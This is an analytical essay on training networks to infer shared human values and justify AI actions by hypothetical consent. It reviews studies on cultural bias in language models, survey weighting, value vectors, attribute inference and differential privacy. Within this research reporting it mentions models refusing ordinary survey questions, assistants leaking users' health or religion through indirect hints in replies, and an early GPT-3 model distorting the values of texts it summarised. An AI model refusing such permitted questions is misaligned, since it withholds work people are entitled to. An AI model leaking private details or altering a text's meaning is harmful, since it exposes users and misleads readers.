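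This shows that building a model in a country is not enough to make it represent the people who live there. A model's origin may still matter, because Qwen3's poor result may reflect its size. It was the smallest of the three, with four billion weights compared with 11 and 12 billion.

### How much of the lean comes from the questionnaire

Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, asked whether a model's position on the map is stable enough to mean anything. They gave 12 models from the United States, Europe, China and Saudi Arabia the ten survey items behind the map, and calibrated the map with answers from 88 countries. They repeated each question with different random seeds, which change the chance element in a model's output. They also varied the instructions, which were neutral, friendly or combative in tone. For every model and question, they calculated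 a noise-to-signal ratio:

NSR = (σ_seed + σ_prompt) / σ_culture

Each σ is a standard deviation, a measure of how widely numbers spread around their average. σ_seed is the spread of a model's answers across random seeds, σ_prompt is the spread across different instructions, and σ_culture is the spread of the models' average answers. For example, if σ_seed is 0.3, σ_prompt is 0.9 and σ_culture is 1.0, the ratio is (0.3 + 0.9) / 1.0 = 1.2. A ratio above 1 means the noise is larger than the differences that researchers want to interpret.

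The ratio exceeded 1 in 49 of 117 cases and reached 5.56 at worst. GPT-4o, a much larger model than most of the others, exceeded the limit on six of its ten questions. Changing only the tone of the instructions moved one model by 2.4 units on the map, which is comparable to the distance between countries. Two of the 12 models refused some questions and so had no position on the map. Llama 3.1, for example, would not rate how justifiable homosexuality or abortion is, and these are among the questions that best distinguish cultures.

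All ten models that could be placed on the map still landed in its self-expression half, including the four from China. Nguyen and Ahmad therefore accept that the models lean this way, but question the usual explanation, that the lean comes from the training data. They point to AceGPT, which its developers trained further on Arabic text. AceGPT refused to answer the question about national pride. When they substituted the midpoint of the scale for the missing answer, purely as an illustration, the countries nearest to AceGPT were in East Asia and Eastern Europe, and no Arab country was close. They conclude that the lean may come partly from the questionnaire, which had only ten questions and which every model had to answer in English.

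This criticism is strongest against comparisons between models. The ratio divides the noise by the differences between models, so it can be high because the models all give similar answers. If 12 models gave answers close to one another but far from those of Ghanaians, the ratio might exceed 1 even though the distance from Ghana was real. The case against the training-data explanation is also weaker than it looks, because asking an Arabic model questions in English could produce Western answers. Czolgowski and Iyasele cite a study of seven models across 64 countries, which found that asking in a country's own language brought the answers only modestly closer to that country's. The models still matched the United States, Chile and Northern Ireland best, and Egypt, Myanmar, Libya and Bangladesh worst.

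Language models' bias toward dominant groups and rich countries matters even if researchers train their network on carefully sampled survey answers. They would probably start from a model already trained on web text. Delphi started from such a model and needed very few human judgments to reach most of its accuracy. Where the survey data are thin, the network's answers could reflect the original model's assumptions.

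### An early model that changed the values in texts

Johnson and colleagues looked for this lean in summaries instead of survey answers. They used a 2021 version of GPT-3, which OpenAI had not yet trained much to follow instructions, to summarize laws, speeches and philosophical works from several countries. They chose texts whose values might conflict with those most Americans report.

One text that GPT-3 summarised was an Australian firearms act of 1996, which makes gun ownership a privilege that depends on public safety. The summary was a warning that the law would lead to the confiscation of all firearms and the end of the right to self-defence, with a call for Australians to ask their representatives to vote against it. The model also turned a feminist argument by Simone de Beauvoir into dating advice full of stereotypes about women, and a humanitarian appeal by Angela Merkel into a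 case for controlling immigration.

The values in United Nations and UNESCO documents changed less often. Johnson and colleagues suggest that the language of consensus protects a text against this drift. Alternatively, these values may already have been close to those in GPT-3's training data, leaving less to change.

These findings are about a model that no longer exists, and they don't show how often it changed a text's values. The researchers ran each English text six times and the others ten to 12 times, and they present the striking outputs as illustrations, not statistics. The findings are still a reason for caution in building the proposal's dataset. UniVaR's builders translated every answer into English, and LLMs write the text in *PLURAL*. If a model changes values while it translates, summarises or expands a text, the network will learn the changed version, and adjusting the sample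 won't reveal the change.

### Whose voice counts within a country

National averages can hide which people in a country a model resembles. Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, put value questions from the European Social Survey to ten commercial models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4. They asked each question 20 times and compared the model's most frequent answer with those of 50,116 people in 29 European countries and Israel. Their score for one person and one question is:

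score = 1 − |person's answer − model's answer| / number of answer options

A score of 1 means the two answers are the same. On average across the questions and models, people who were comfortable on their household income scored 0.039 higher than those who were struggling most. People with more education and white-collar workers also scored higher. Protestants scored 0.051 higher than Muslims and Eastern Orthodox Christians, and Muslims had the lowest scores of any social group in the study. The largest gap between countries was 0.090, between Sweden and Bulgaria.

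These differences are small. If every question had five options, the income gap would put the models' answers about a fifth of a step further from those of the poorest group on an average question. Still, the differences were in the same direction for every indicator of social class. Wightman and colleagues suggest that questions about gender equality and same-sex couples may explain part of the religious gap, because most models either refused to answer them or supported equal rights.

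In their results, people living on farms or in the countryside matched the models better than city dwellers did, and people who spent the least time online matched the models about as well as the heaviest users did. These results don't fit the idea that models simply reflect the views of whoever writes most online.

A model can also appear to represent many people by avoiding a position. On a five-point scale, a model that always answers 3 scores at least 0.6 with everyone. Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest overall score, 0.745, but it tended to choose the middle of the scale. Wightman and colleagues found that people's own use of extreme answers didn't explain the main differences between groups.

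### Correcting a sample with weights

The standard remedy for a lopsided sample is to give some people's answers more weight than others. Suppose a rich region has 20% of the world's population and a poor region has 80%, but a survey of 100 people includes 90 from the rich region and 10 from the poor one. In the sample, 80% of people from the rich region and 30% of those from the poor one endorse a value.

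The raw estimate follows the sample's proportions:

0.9 × 80 + 0.1 × 30 = 75%

The weighted estimate uses the population's proportions:

0.2 × 80 + 0.8 × 30 = 40%

Weighting the responses by population moves the value from comfortable majority support to minority support without changing anyone's answer. A person's weight is their region's share of the population divided by its share of the sample. Each respondent from the rich region gets a weight of 0.2 / 0.9, or about 0.22, and each respondent from the poor region gets a weight of 0.8 / 0.1, or 8. One respondent from the poor region counts as much as 36 from the rich region.

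This makes the estimate less precise. The usual measure is the effective sample size, the number of people in a simple random sample that would give about the same precision:

effective sample size = (Σ w)² / Σ w²

Here w is each person's weight, and both sums run over all 100 respondents. The weights add up to 90 × 0.22 + 10 × 8 = 100. Their squares add up to 90 × 0.049 + 10 × 64 = 644. The effective sample size is 100² / 644, or about 15.5, so the 100 interviews give roughly as much information as 15 or 16 would.

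If one more of the ten poor respondents had endorsed the value, the weighted estimate would have risen from 40% to 48%. The margin of error is about 23 percentage points, so the data are consistent with support anywhere from 17% to 63%, and the researchers can't tell whether a majority endorses the value. If they also add random noise to protect privacy, it distorts the results for small groups most. Only more interviews in the poor region would solve the problem.

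Weighting also relies on the people in the sample resembling the people they represent. Suppose the researchers recruited online, and 32% of the poor region uses the internet. If 30% of its internet users endorse the value but only 10% of its offline residents do, true support is about 16% in the region and 29% worldwide. The weighted estimate would still be about 40%, because the sample includes nobody from the offline majority.

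Web text is harder to correct because a page often doesn't show who wrote it. Developers can give a language more weight, for example by repeating its pages during training. But if most of those pages come from news sites and religious organisations in the capital city, repeating them gives more influence to those organisations and not to the farmers who speak the same language.

Wightman and colleagues tested whether countries differ in how closely they match the models just because some have more graduates or rich people. They weighted each country's respondents so that all countries had roughly the same mix of education, income, religion and other characteristics. The gaps between countries hardly shrank. For Claude Opus 4.6, the standard deviation of the country averages fell only from 0.0315 to 0.0294. Balancing a dataset by social class would therefore leave most of the difference between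 countries.

### Training a model for each country

*PLURAL* instead tries to make survey data useful for training. It samples 100 respondents from each of 20 countries in the joint World Values Survey and European Values Study data, so that small countries have as many respondents as large ones. LLMs then turn each person's answers into realistic requests for advice, each with one reply that fits the person's values and one that doesn't. This produces about 500,000 examples.

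The builders then trained separate versions of Llama 3.1, a model with eight billion weights, for India, Brazil, Japan, Malaysia and Zimbabwe. The training made the fitting reply more probable relative to the other one. They tested each version on 900 dilemmas, such as whether a company should pay bonuses according to merit or equally. Another LLM scored the answers on nine cultural dimensions, and the builders compared the scores with each country's figures from GLOBE, an earlier study of national cultures. Training reduced the average error by between 15.7% (Japan) and 27.7% (India), while telling the original model the user's country reduced it by at most 6.3%.

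In *PLURAL*, 176 people also judged pairs of replies. Evaluators in India said the trained model's reply was more typical of their country's values than the original model's about 72% of the time, and those in Japan did so about 71% of the time. In Brazil the figure was 58%, which could have been chance. Other evaluators compared the trained model with one trained on a rival dataset, Community Alignment. Indians preferred *PLURAL*'s model 62% of the time, but Brazilians showed no clear preference.

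These results show that a model can learn from survey answers, but they are weaker evidence that the models represent whole countries. GLOBE's figures come from middle managers, who are unlikely to represent farm workers or the unemployed. The human evaluators were mostly young and male, and the recruitment website had too few people in Malaysia or Zimbabwe to test the models for those countries. The builders also chose the dilemmas on which the two models differed most, which makes a difference easier to detect but makes the results less informative about everyday use.

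Improving a model's representation of one group can also leave another as the worst represented. Czolgowski and Iyasele retrained Bielik on the five types of people it had represented worst, all of them American. Its average distance for those five types fell by 16.8%, and all five improved. Afterwards, the five types it represented worst were all older Chinese people, which a developer who checked only the targeted groups would have missed.

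### What the corrections do to disagreement

Training for accuracy tends to make a model's answers more alike. The answers from the five versions of Llama moved closer to those of their target countries, but kept only about 18% of the variation between those countries. A simpler method, training the model to imitate the preferred replies, kept 30%. This suggests the loss comes more from the training method than from the data.

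The models that Zhang and colleagues trained on World Values Survey answers also became more uniform. Training improved their match with real respondents by 1.7 to 11.9 points on a 100-point scale, but the researchers traced much of that improvement to models repeating the most popular answer. When real respondents were asked how often they attend religious services, their answers were spread over seven options, and 39% chose the most common one. The trained models mostly chose that option regardless of whom they were simulating.

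They also trained the models without any American or Australian respondents. The flattening persisted, and one model gave almost the same answers for every country. Removing rich English-speaking countries from the data therefore doesn't protect against flattening, because training can replace one dominant opinion with another.

These results compare cultures with one another, but Abels and colleagues also looked at disagreement within each culture. Their method builds personas from values instead of demographics. For each real respondent, they turn the person's answers to the questions behind the Inglehart-Welzel map into short descriptions and tell a model to answer new questions as that person would. They then average the results over many respondents from the same country.

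In tests of 12 models on ten countries, value personas predicted the average answer better than a country label or a demographic profile did for most combinations of model and country. The largest improvements were for countries that the models had represented poorly, such as Ghana. But the method needs survey answers from real Ghanaians, so it can't help people whom no survey has reached.

Even so, the simulated answers within each country varied much less than real ones. Raising the model's temperature, a setting that makes less likely answers more common, would add variety but also shift the average. Abels and colleagues therefore combine it with a correction:

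new share of option k ∝ (old share of option k)^(1/T) × exp(β × r_k)

T is the temperature, r_k is the number of the option on the scale, and ∝ means that the results are rescaled to add up to 100%. The number β tilts the answers towards one end of the scale, just enough to restore the original average. Take a model whose answers on a five-point scale are heavily concentrated on option 4, and set T to 2:

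| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original answers | 1.0% | 4.0% | 10.0% | 80.0% | 5.0% | 3.84 |
| Higher temperature only | 5.8% | 11.5% | 18.2% | 51.6% | 12.9% | 3.54 |
| With the correction | 2.5% | 6.7% | 14.6% | 56.7% | 19.5% | 3.84 |

Abels and colleagues set each question's temperature using the other questions, and the corrected answers varied about as much as real ones. This is useful for forecasting a survey result but less useful for finding a minority, because the procedure adds disagreement by formula without identifying who disagrees. If a fifth of Ghanaians would choose 1 and the model had missed them, the correction would spread the answers around 4 and leave the group almost invisible.

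### Balanced data in borrowed categories

Even if researchers interviewed a large random sample of everyone alive, they would still choose which questions to ask, which answers to allow and how to group the results. Most frameworks in this field come from psychologists and political scientists at Western universities.

*PLURAL* shows how such a decision can remove information before training starts. Its builders sorted the survey into 59 groups of questions and, following a classification by the American psychologist Milton Rokeach, kept the 41 about what people ought to do. They left out questions about perceptions of the world and personal practices, including how often someone attends religious services. Attendance may be among the best evidence of what a person values if they regard worship as a duty.

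Grouping people by country has a similar effect. *PLURAL*'s samples match each country's population by sex, age and education, but not by ethnicity or religion. A minority that makes up 2% of a country would have about two people in a sample of 100 and might have none.

The choice of questions can change which differences look important. Across all the questions in the study by Wightman and colleagues, a person's country alone explained 7% to 28% of the variation in how well the models matched them. On the 21 questions from Schwartz's theory of basic values, country explained much less for most of the models. Wightman and colleagues also cite research which found that value scales from the World Values Survey can't support meaningful comparisons outside advanced post-industrial democracies. If so, adding more respondents from poor countries would improve the sample without fixing the scales.

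Western researchers first proposed the seven cooperative values as a theory, then found them in ethnographies from every region. A Western origin doesn't make these categories wrong. But the test could only find the values the researchers were looking for, because coders with a list of seven won't record an eighth, however common it is.

The same problem can affect a survey about the woman with cancer. A yes-or-no question about whether the doctor should tell her covers only whether she receives the information. Relatives like those interviewed in China, who decided within the family whether to tell the patient, could tick "no", but their answer would look the same as that of someone who thinks she should never find out.

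Researchers could let people in each culture write the questions and name the values themselves. That would record more of what they mean, but the network would then need a way to determine whether a value named in Seoul is the same as one named in Lagos. Yao and colleagues used an LLM for a similar matching task.

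## Opacity and privacy

Even with a fair sample and well-chosen questions, people would have trouble checking the result. Suppose the hospital's system sends the woman her prognosis, and its operators tell her that she would agree to this because people in every culture value honesty. She could ask why the network scored honesty as shared, whose answers produced the score, and how the system will apply that value in her case. A neural network makes all three questions hard to answer.

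The reason for the score matters. The network may have detected real agreement, or it may have learned that respondents in some countries say yes to whatever an interviewer reads out. That habit is no evidence that the woman would agree to anything. Reading the weights doesn't show which of the two the network learned, because there can be billions of weights and none is labeled.

The source of the data matters because "you would agree" may be a claim about other people. The most direct check is to remove a group's answers, retrain the network and see how much the scores change. This is feasible for a small model trained on survey answers, but retraining an LLM for every group would be very expensive. The check would also miss whatever the network had learned before it saw those answers, which in Delphi's case was most of what it needed.

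A person can accept a value and still object to how a system applies it. The woman may think of honesty as a conversation with her doctor, not a notification on her phone. A model also may not apply its values the same way everywhere. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) treats the values a model expresses as the joint product of its training, the context and its reasoning as it answers.

### Looking for values inside a language model

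Interpretability research tries to work out what the numbers inside a network represent and how they affect its output. In *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, Han, Lim and colleagues (2026) compared the values a model expresses without special instruction with those it expresses when told to prioritise them. Using Schwartz's ten basic values, they had models answer 26,334 opening questions from real chatbot conversations, both with and without that instruction. Another LLM then sorted the answers by whether they expressed the value in question.

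As a language model processes text, each layer adds to a running list of numbers called the residual stream. Han and colleagues averaged these numbers over each set of answers and subtracted one average from the other:

value vector = average when the answer expresses the value − average when it does not

If this vector really affects how the model expresses the value, adding it to the residual stream should change the answers:

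steered numbers = original numbers + α × value vector

Here α sets the strength of the change. The researchers tested a seven-billion-weight version of Qwen2.5 on a values questionnaire with a six-point scale. Across five languages, vectors from the uninstructed answers raised the score for the matching value by an average of 1.74 points, and vectors from the instructed answers raised it by an average of 2.21.

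The two kinds of vector overlap, and the part they share arranges the ten values roughly as Schwartz's theory does, with similar values close together and conflicting ones far apart. This suggests the vectors capture something about meaning, although the training text probably included discussions of Schwartz's theory.

When the researchers removed the overlap, the instructed vectors still raised scores by 1.62 points, but the uninstructed ones raised them by only 0.47. The instructed vectors for different values also shared a component, which Han and colleagues link to a general tendency to follow instructions. Adding this component made the model better at obeying an instruction about grammatical gender in translation, which is unrelated to Schwartz's values. When a model is told to be honest, its response may therefore partly reflect this general tendency.

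In *BACH-V*, Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2026) trained detectors on abstract descriptions of ten values, such as equality and patriotism. In six open models, the detectors also responded to stories involving the value and to the models' reasoning about what to do. Adding the vector for a value shifted the models' decisions but didn't change how they interpreted the abstract descriptions. A model could therefore explain equality as before while giving it less weight in its decisions.

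Other researchers have looked for the parts of a network that matter most to traits such as honesty. An attention head is a component that selects which earlier words the network draws on as it processes the current one. Ma, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Multi-Value Alignment via Value Localization in LLMs*, tested how well each head's output distinguished honest answers from dishonest ones, and ran similar tests for traits such as harmlessness and helpfulness. For each trait, they then suppressed the 15% of heads that did best. Suppressing the honesty heads in Llama 3.1, with eight billion weights, reduced the share of answers that an LLM judged honest from 61% to 14%. Suppressing the same number of random heads reduced it only to 41%. The heads for honesty, harmlessness and helpfulness overlapped considerably, so suppressing those for one trait affected the others. *Controllable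 Value Alignment in Large Language Models through Neuron-Level Editing* (2026) works at the finer scale of individual neurons, sorting them by whether they support a value, oppose it or do neither.

These experiments are good evidence that researchers can find numbers inside a model that influence how it expresses a value. They do not explain why a network would score the value as shared. Finding a vector for benevolence shows that the model represents benevolence, but not that most Ghanaians endorse it. Researchers could look inside a network for the features behind its estimate of endorsement, but these studies did not attempt that. Like the studies of ethnographies, they started from a fixed list of values, and they relied heavily on LLMs to write or label the examples.

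### Publishing the values as plain sentences

A defender of the proposal can reply that nobody needs to look inside the network, because developers could publish its results as sentences that anyone could contest, such as "Tell patients the truth about their condition". People judge a law by its text, without knowing what the legislators who voted for it were thinking. Readers would catch some errors, such as the inclusion of revenge in the list. But the published sentences are only useful if they describe what the system does.

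In *Knowing But Not Doing*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) tested whether models' statements about their values predict their choices. They gave ten LLMs a standard values questionnaire and 3,000 dilemmas based on Reddit posts, with possible actions that expressed different values. The models' questionnaire scores correlated with their choices at only 0.32 on average, compared with 0.41 for 47 people who answered a smaller set of dilemmas. Both figures are imprecise, because each correlation compares only ten pairs of numbers, one for each value. Readers of a published list of values need to know what the system will do, so it is not much of a defence that people are also inconsistent.

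The size of the gap between models' stated preferences and their choices depends partly on the method. *Mind the Gap* (2026) found that stated preferences matched forced choices in particular cases much better when models could decline to rank values they had no clear preference between. But when models could also answer "depends" in the particular cases, many consistently did, and the match disappeared or reversed. A hospital system has to either send the message or hold it back, so it can't answer "depends".

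Even a model that followed every principle on the published list would need some way of combining them, and the same list can lead to different decisions depending on the method. Suppose the list contains three principles: be honest, avoid causing distress, and respect the family's wishes. If each principle counts equally, the hospital withholds the woman's prognosis by two to one. If only the most reliable principle counts, and that is honesty, the hospital tells her.

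In *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026) used LLMs to turn people's choices between pairs of chatbot replies into lists of written principles, then used the principles to predict other choices. Given the same list, an LLM reading it and a simple majority vote among its principles picked the same reply 73% of the time, where random picks would agree 50% of the time. Different LLMs also interpreted single principles differently. They agreed on which reply a principle favoured 73% of the time, compared with 81% within a single model.

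Clifford and colleagues then filtered out weak principles and rewrote marginal ones, using examples of where each had succeeded and failed. Agreement between the LLM and the majority vote rose to 78%, and the vote predicted people's choices about as well as the LLM did (65% against 66%). This suggests that the defender's reply could be improved by having developers publish the rule for combining the principles along with the principles, and choose a rule simple enough for outsiders to run. However, both methods got about a third of the choices wrong, and people were choosing between chatbot replies, not resolving moral dilemmas.

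The way developers select principles for publication can also work against small groups. *Beyond Preferences* (2026) scores some of its candidate principles by how well they predict people's choices:

score = correct predictions / (relevant choices + α)

This α is a smoothing factor that stops a principle from scoring highly on a handful of cases. If α is 5, a principle that is correct for 2 out of 2 choices gets 2/7, or 0.29, while one that is correct for 70 out of 100 gets 70/105, or 0.67. This is a sensible protection against flukes, but a principle that matters only to a small community would probably score badly. The method partly makes up for this by taking half of its principles from lists that stakeholders write, which it doesn't score this way.

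Contesting a sentence also requires people to notice that it is wrong. In *AI and My Values*, Yun, Su and Wang (2026) had 20 people chat with a bot for a month. An LLM then inferred their values from the chats and explained its conclusions to them. Its predictions matched their questionnaire answers only moderately, overestimating how much they valued self-direction and underestimating how much they valued tradition. The participants objected to some of its conclusions, for example when it missed cultural nuance, but 13 of the 20 left convinced that AI can understand human values. Yun and colleagues warn that people may rely too heavily on such explanations. Someone who hears a fluent account of why they would agree may come to believe it.

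### What people's text gives away

Yun and colleagues' participants had volunteered for a study, unlike most people whose posts, searches and purchases could reveal their values. *Whose Values?* (2025) mentions a project that built value profiles of 19,000 Reddit users from 11.4 million comments. People who post in public know that others may read their comments, but may not expect anyone to combine hundreds of them into a profile. Conversations with chatbots carry the same risk because, according to *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026), they routinely contain sensitive details that, when combined, may reveal things users don't expect.

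Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations*, used language models to predict the politics of about 3,500 users of the website Debate.org who had identified themselves as Republicans or Democrats, and about 2,000 Reddit users. The models gave a prediction and a confidence level for each text, and the researchers combined the most confident predictions for each person. Using only texts on subjects other than politics, GPT-4o achieved an F1 score of 0.685 on Debate.org and 0.799 on Reddit. Random guessing would score about 0.5. Texts about religion, economics and science revealed more about a person's politics than texts about sport or music, but references to Taylor Swift or Tesla were also useful clues.

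The Reddit result probably overstates how easily a model could classify an ordinary user. The researchers picked people whose comments were popular in a strongly partisan forum, and most people are less partisan. They also left out everyone who supports neither party.

Models can infer many other attributes. In *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs*, Yan, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested models on artificial comments labelled with attributes such as age, income, occupation and place of birth. GPT-4o inferred these correctly 71% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Pro 68%. Llama 2, a smaller model, was right about place of birth 84% of the time but about education only 16%. Stronger models have since replaced all three, so current systems would probably score higher.

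Yan and colleagues reduced GPT-4o's accuracy to 27% by having an LLM rewrite the comments to remove the most revealing details. Developers could do the same to their training data, but the details that identify people are often the ones that explain their values. If a daughter writes that her imam advised her to tell her mother the truth, deleting the mention of the imam protects her privacy but also removes her reason for telling the truth.

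A system can also reveal what it knows about people when it acts for them. In *InferPriv*, Huang, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested assistants that had stored notes about an invented user, including evidence of a health condition, a religion or money trouble. The assistant answered a routine message, such as one about a hotel booking, and another LLM tried to guess the sensitive attribute from the reply. An assistant might never mention diabetes, for example, but ask for a fridge for medical supplies and a low-sugar breakfast. The table gives the results when the assistants had instructions to protect privacy:

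| Model | Reply named the attribute | Recipient could infer it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 0.0% | 25.2% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 0.9% | 16.2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.0% | 16.3% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 2.9% | 27.4% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 14.7% | 37.4% |

The recipient had three guesses, and the researchers subtracted the rate at which it guessed the attribute correctly when the notes contained no evidence of it. They counted a leak if any of five replies revealed the attribute, so the rate for a single reply would be lower. Still, checking only for explicit statements would have found almost no leaks from three of the assistants. An AI system that stores people's values to act on them could reveal those values in the same way.

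### Permission to be modelled

Article 9 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives some of this information special protection. It prohibits organisations from processing personal data that reveal political opinions or religious or philosophical beliefs, among other things, unless an exception applies. The exceptions include explicit consent, data that the person has manifestly made public, and some research with safeguards. In 2022, the EU's Court of Justice held that the protection also covers information that reveals such matters indirectly, in a case about publishing partners' names, which can reveal a person's sexual orientation.

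A developer who infers religious beliefs from someone's comments about food would therefore find it hard to argue that Article 9 doesn't apply. The person made the comments public, but not necessarily the belief. It is less clear whether a general value, such as putting honesty before kindness, counts as a philosophical belief. If it does, developers may need people's actual consent to collect evidence of what those people would consent to.

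Hibbard (2015), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, argued that people cannot adequately describe their values with any set of rules, so AI systems should learn them statistically. He called his design "collectivist and intrusive" and said it went against his somewhat libertarian instincts, but he defended it because he thought a more libertarian approach would lead to competition between AI systems, which could be dangerous.

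A less intrusive design could ask people to consent to being modelled in return for having their values represented. This would be fairer than profiling them without asking, but it would leave out those who refuse, and they probably differ from those who accept. Suppose 20% of people refuse, and 95% of them think privacy is very important, compared with 60% of those who accept. The network would estimate support for privacy at 60%, although the true figure is 0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 95 = 67%. Refusing would not protect people very well either, because if enough people with similar tastes and backgrounds agree to be modelled, the system can infer a good deal about someone who declined.

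### Adding noise to protect individuals

Differential privacy is a way to publish facts about a group while hiding each member's contribution. Cynthia Dwork and three colleagues introduced it in 2006. The idea is to add random noise to a result so that it would be almost as likely whether or not any one person had taken part. For every possible set of results, and for any person, the method must satisfy:

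P(result with the person's data) ≤ e^ε × P(result without the person's data)

The same must hold with the two sides swapped. P stands for probability, e is about 2.718, and ε (epsilon) is the privacy setting, with smaller values giving stronger protection. When ε is 0.1, e^ε is about 1.105, so taking part can make a result at most about 10.5% more likely.

Suppose researchers want to publish how many people in a group endorse a value. One person can change this count by at most 1. The standard method adds noise from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero and falls away on both sides, and the standard deviation of the noise is:

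standard deviation = √2 / ε = 1.414 / 0.1 ≈ 14

The noise is the same size whatever the size of the group, so it matters much more for small ones. The table shows its effect when 60% of a group really endorse the value:

| Group size | Noise as a share of the group | Chance that the majority disappears |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 | 0.14% | practically zero |
| 500 | 2.8% | 0.3% |
| 50 | 28% | 30% |

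Thirty of the 50 people in the group endorse the value. The published count would often fall anywhere between 16 and 44, and three times in ten it would show no majority.

Publishing more results makes this worse, because each one reveals a little more about everyone in the group. If researchers publish counts for seven values and keep the total privacy setting at 0.1, the noise on each count has a standard deviation of about 99, almost twice the size of the smaller group.

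Engineers can apply the same idea while training a network by limiting how far any one person's data can change the weights and adding noise to the changes. The network can still learn a pattern that appears in thousands of people's answers, but it may miss one that appears in only a few dozen.

Differential privacy hides whether a particular person's data affected the result, but a network trained with it could still infer a stranger's religion from her posts, because the network would have learned the general pattern from other people. Yan and colleagues note that such methods have had limited success against this kind of inference.

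### Hiding minorities or counting them

Privacy therefore conflicts with fair representation. A rule that looks at each group separately protects minorities from being outvoted, but it relies on the small counts that noise distorts most. If 35 of the 50 people in each of 20 communities endorse a value, a privacy setting of 0.1 gives each community an 18% chance of appearing to lack a majority. The chance that at least one of them does so is 98%, and a rule that requires a majority in every community would then wrongly reject the value.

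If the researchers instead published one count for all 1,000 people, the noise would be 1.4% of the total, and the value would pass comfortably. Strong privacy therefore gives developers a reason to pool people into large groups, where the majority's answers dominate. It also prevents anyone from learning how much a particular person's answers affected the result.

Interviewing more people in each community would help, but some communities have few members, and members of a persecuted minority may not want to answer. Developers could also reduce the noise by weakening the privacy protection. At a privacy setting of 1, the noise would be only 2.8% of a group of 50, but one person's taking part could make a given result up to 2.7 times as likely. People in a small religious community might accept that risk to have their values counted, or they might prefer to stay hidden. The noisy data would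 not show which they prefer, so developers would have to ask them.

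## What hypothetical consent can justify

The last step of the proposal turns a finding about people's values into permission for AI systems to act. As an argument, it has three premises:

1. Nearly everyone holds value V.
2. Whoever holds V would consent to this system acting on V.
3. What people would consent to is permissible.

If all three are true, the system may act on V, but only towards the people who hold it. A patient who agrees to an operation doesn't allow the surgeon to operate on the man in the next bed. If 95% of eight billion people hold V, the argument leaves out 400 million people, as well as animals and people not yet born. Unlike the losers of an election, they have had no vote, which weakens any defence that a large majority may bind everyone as it does in an election.

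The more values a system acts on, the fewer people hold all of them. If 95% of people hold each of five values, and holding one doesn't make a person more or less likely to hold another, only 0.95⁵, or about 77%, hold all five.

### Holding a value and accepting a system

People can hold V and still refuse to let a system act on it. They may disagree with its developers about what V requires, just as people who value honesty disagree about the son's request. They may also distrust the system. Someone who wants patients to hear the truth might still expect hospital software to send it to the wrong person, or suspect that the hospital bought the software to save its doctors' time. Others may agree with everything a system does but object to its having the power to do it.

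Each of these doubts reduces the share of people who would consent. Suppose 95% of people value honesty towards patients, and 70% of them think it requires telling the woman despite her son's request. Of those, 60% would trust software to tell her, and 80% of that group would accept the hospital letting it do so without asking her first. The share who would consent is then 0.95 × 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.8, or about 32%. These figures are invented, but training a network only on questions about values would give it no information about the last two percentages.

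Researchers could instead ask people about the system itself, for example whether they would let this hospital's software send such messages. The answers would be better evidence of consent and would make the search for shared values largely unnecessary, but researchers would have to ask again whenever the software changed.

Even someone who would say yes may object to not being asked. David Enoch (2017), in *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy*, cites an example from Japa Pallikkathayil in which a colleague who is away would gladly lend you a book if you asked, but would resent your taking it without asking. Even if a neural network correctly predicted that she would say yes, the prediction would not excuse taking the book.

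### What Rawls and Scanlon use agreement for

Much modern political philosophy relies on agreements that nobody has made, so the third premise may seem to have eminent supporters. Rawls asked which principles people would choose for their society from behind the veil of ignorance. *A Theory of Justice* gives his answer, and *Reconstructing AI Ethics Principles* quotes a later version of it. Under his principles, everyone has the same basic liberties. Social and economic inequalities are acceptable only if everyone has a fair chance at the better positions and the inequalities benefit the worst-off most.

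The philosopher T. M. Scanlon asks which principles nobody could reasonably reject. A rule that let doctors lie to patients whenever it was convenient would fail his test, because patients would have a strong objection and doctors would have only a weak reason to insist on it.

In social contract theories, imagined parties choose rules in a specified setting, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contemporary Approaches to the Social Contract*. Their choice gives real people a reason to follow the rules, provided they can share the parties' reasons for choosing them.

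The proposal has imagined parties, since the network predicts what people would accept, but it doesn't specify a setting. Its developers would have to decide what the imagined people know about the system and whether the alternative is a different system or none at all. Someone might accept a mediocre system over nothing but reject it if a better one were available. The condition about shared reasons is harder to meet. If the network returns only a score, the woman doesn't know the reasons behind the predicted agreement, so she can't tell whether she shares them.

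Modern contract theories, such as those of Rawls and Scanlon, appeal to people's reason and not to their power to bind themselves by consenting, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. These theories support the claim that a rule is fair if people would agree to it under fair conditions, or could not reasonably reject it. But showing that a rule is fair does not give a particular company or hospital permission to impose it. Two neighbours might agree that a third has a fair plan for sharing their parking spaces and still deny that he may tow their cars to enforce it.

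Rawls reaches a single answer only by removing the information that makes people disagree. Gerald Gaus, another political philosopher, argues that parties who resembled real people would agree that each of several arrangements was better than none, but would disagree about which was best. Developers who accurately predicted real people's agreement should expect the same result. They might find that people everywhere would prefer a hospital with either rule, telling patients directly or asking them first, to one with no rule, but that would not mean people had agreed to either rule in particular.

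### Dworkin's objection

Ronald Dworkin, a philosopher of law, objected to Rawls that a hypothetical contract is no contract at all, not even a weak one. In one of his examples, a man who doesn't know the value of his painting would have sold it for $100 on Monday. On Tuesday he learns that it is worth far more. Proving that he would have agreed on Monday doesn't justify making him sell it for $100 on Wednesday.

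On this view, consent is a power that belongs to each person, and it changes what others may do only when that person uses it. Enoch compares hypothetical consent used in this way to hypothetical water, which doesn't quench thirst. He isn't sure that Dworkin's criticism is fair to Rawls. The criticism does apply to the proposal, which needs consent to give permission and not only to test whether a rule is fair.

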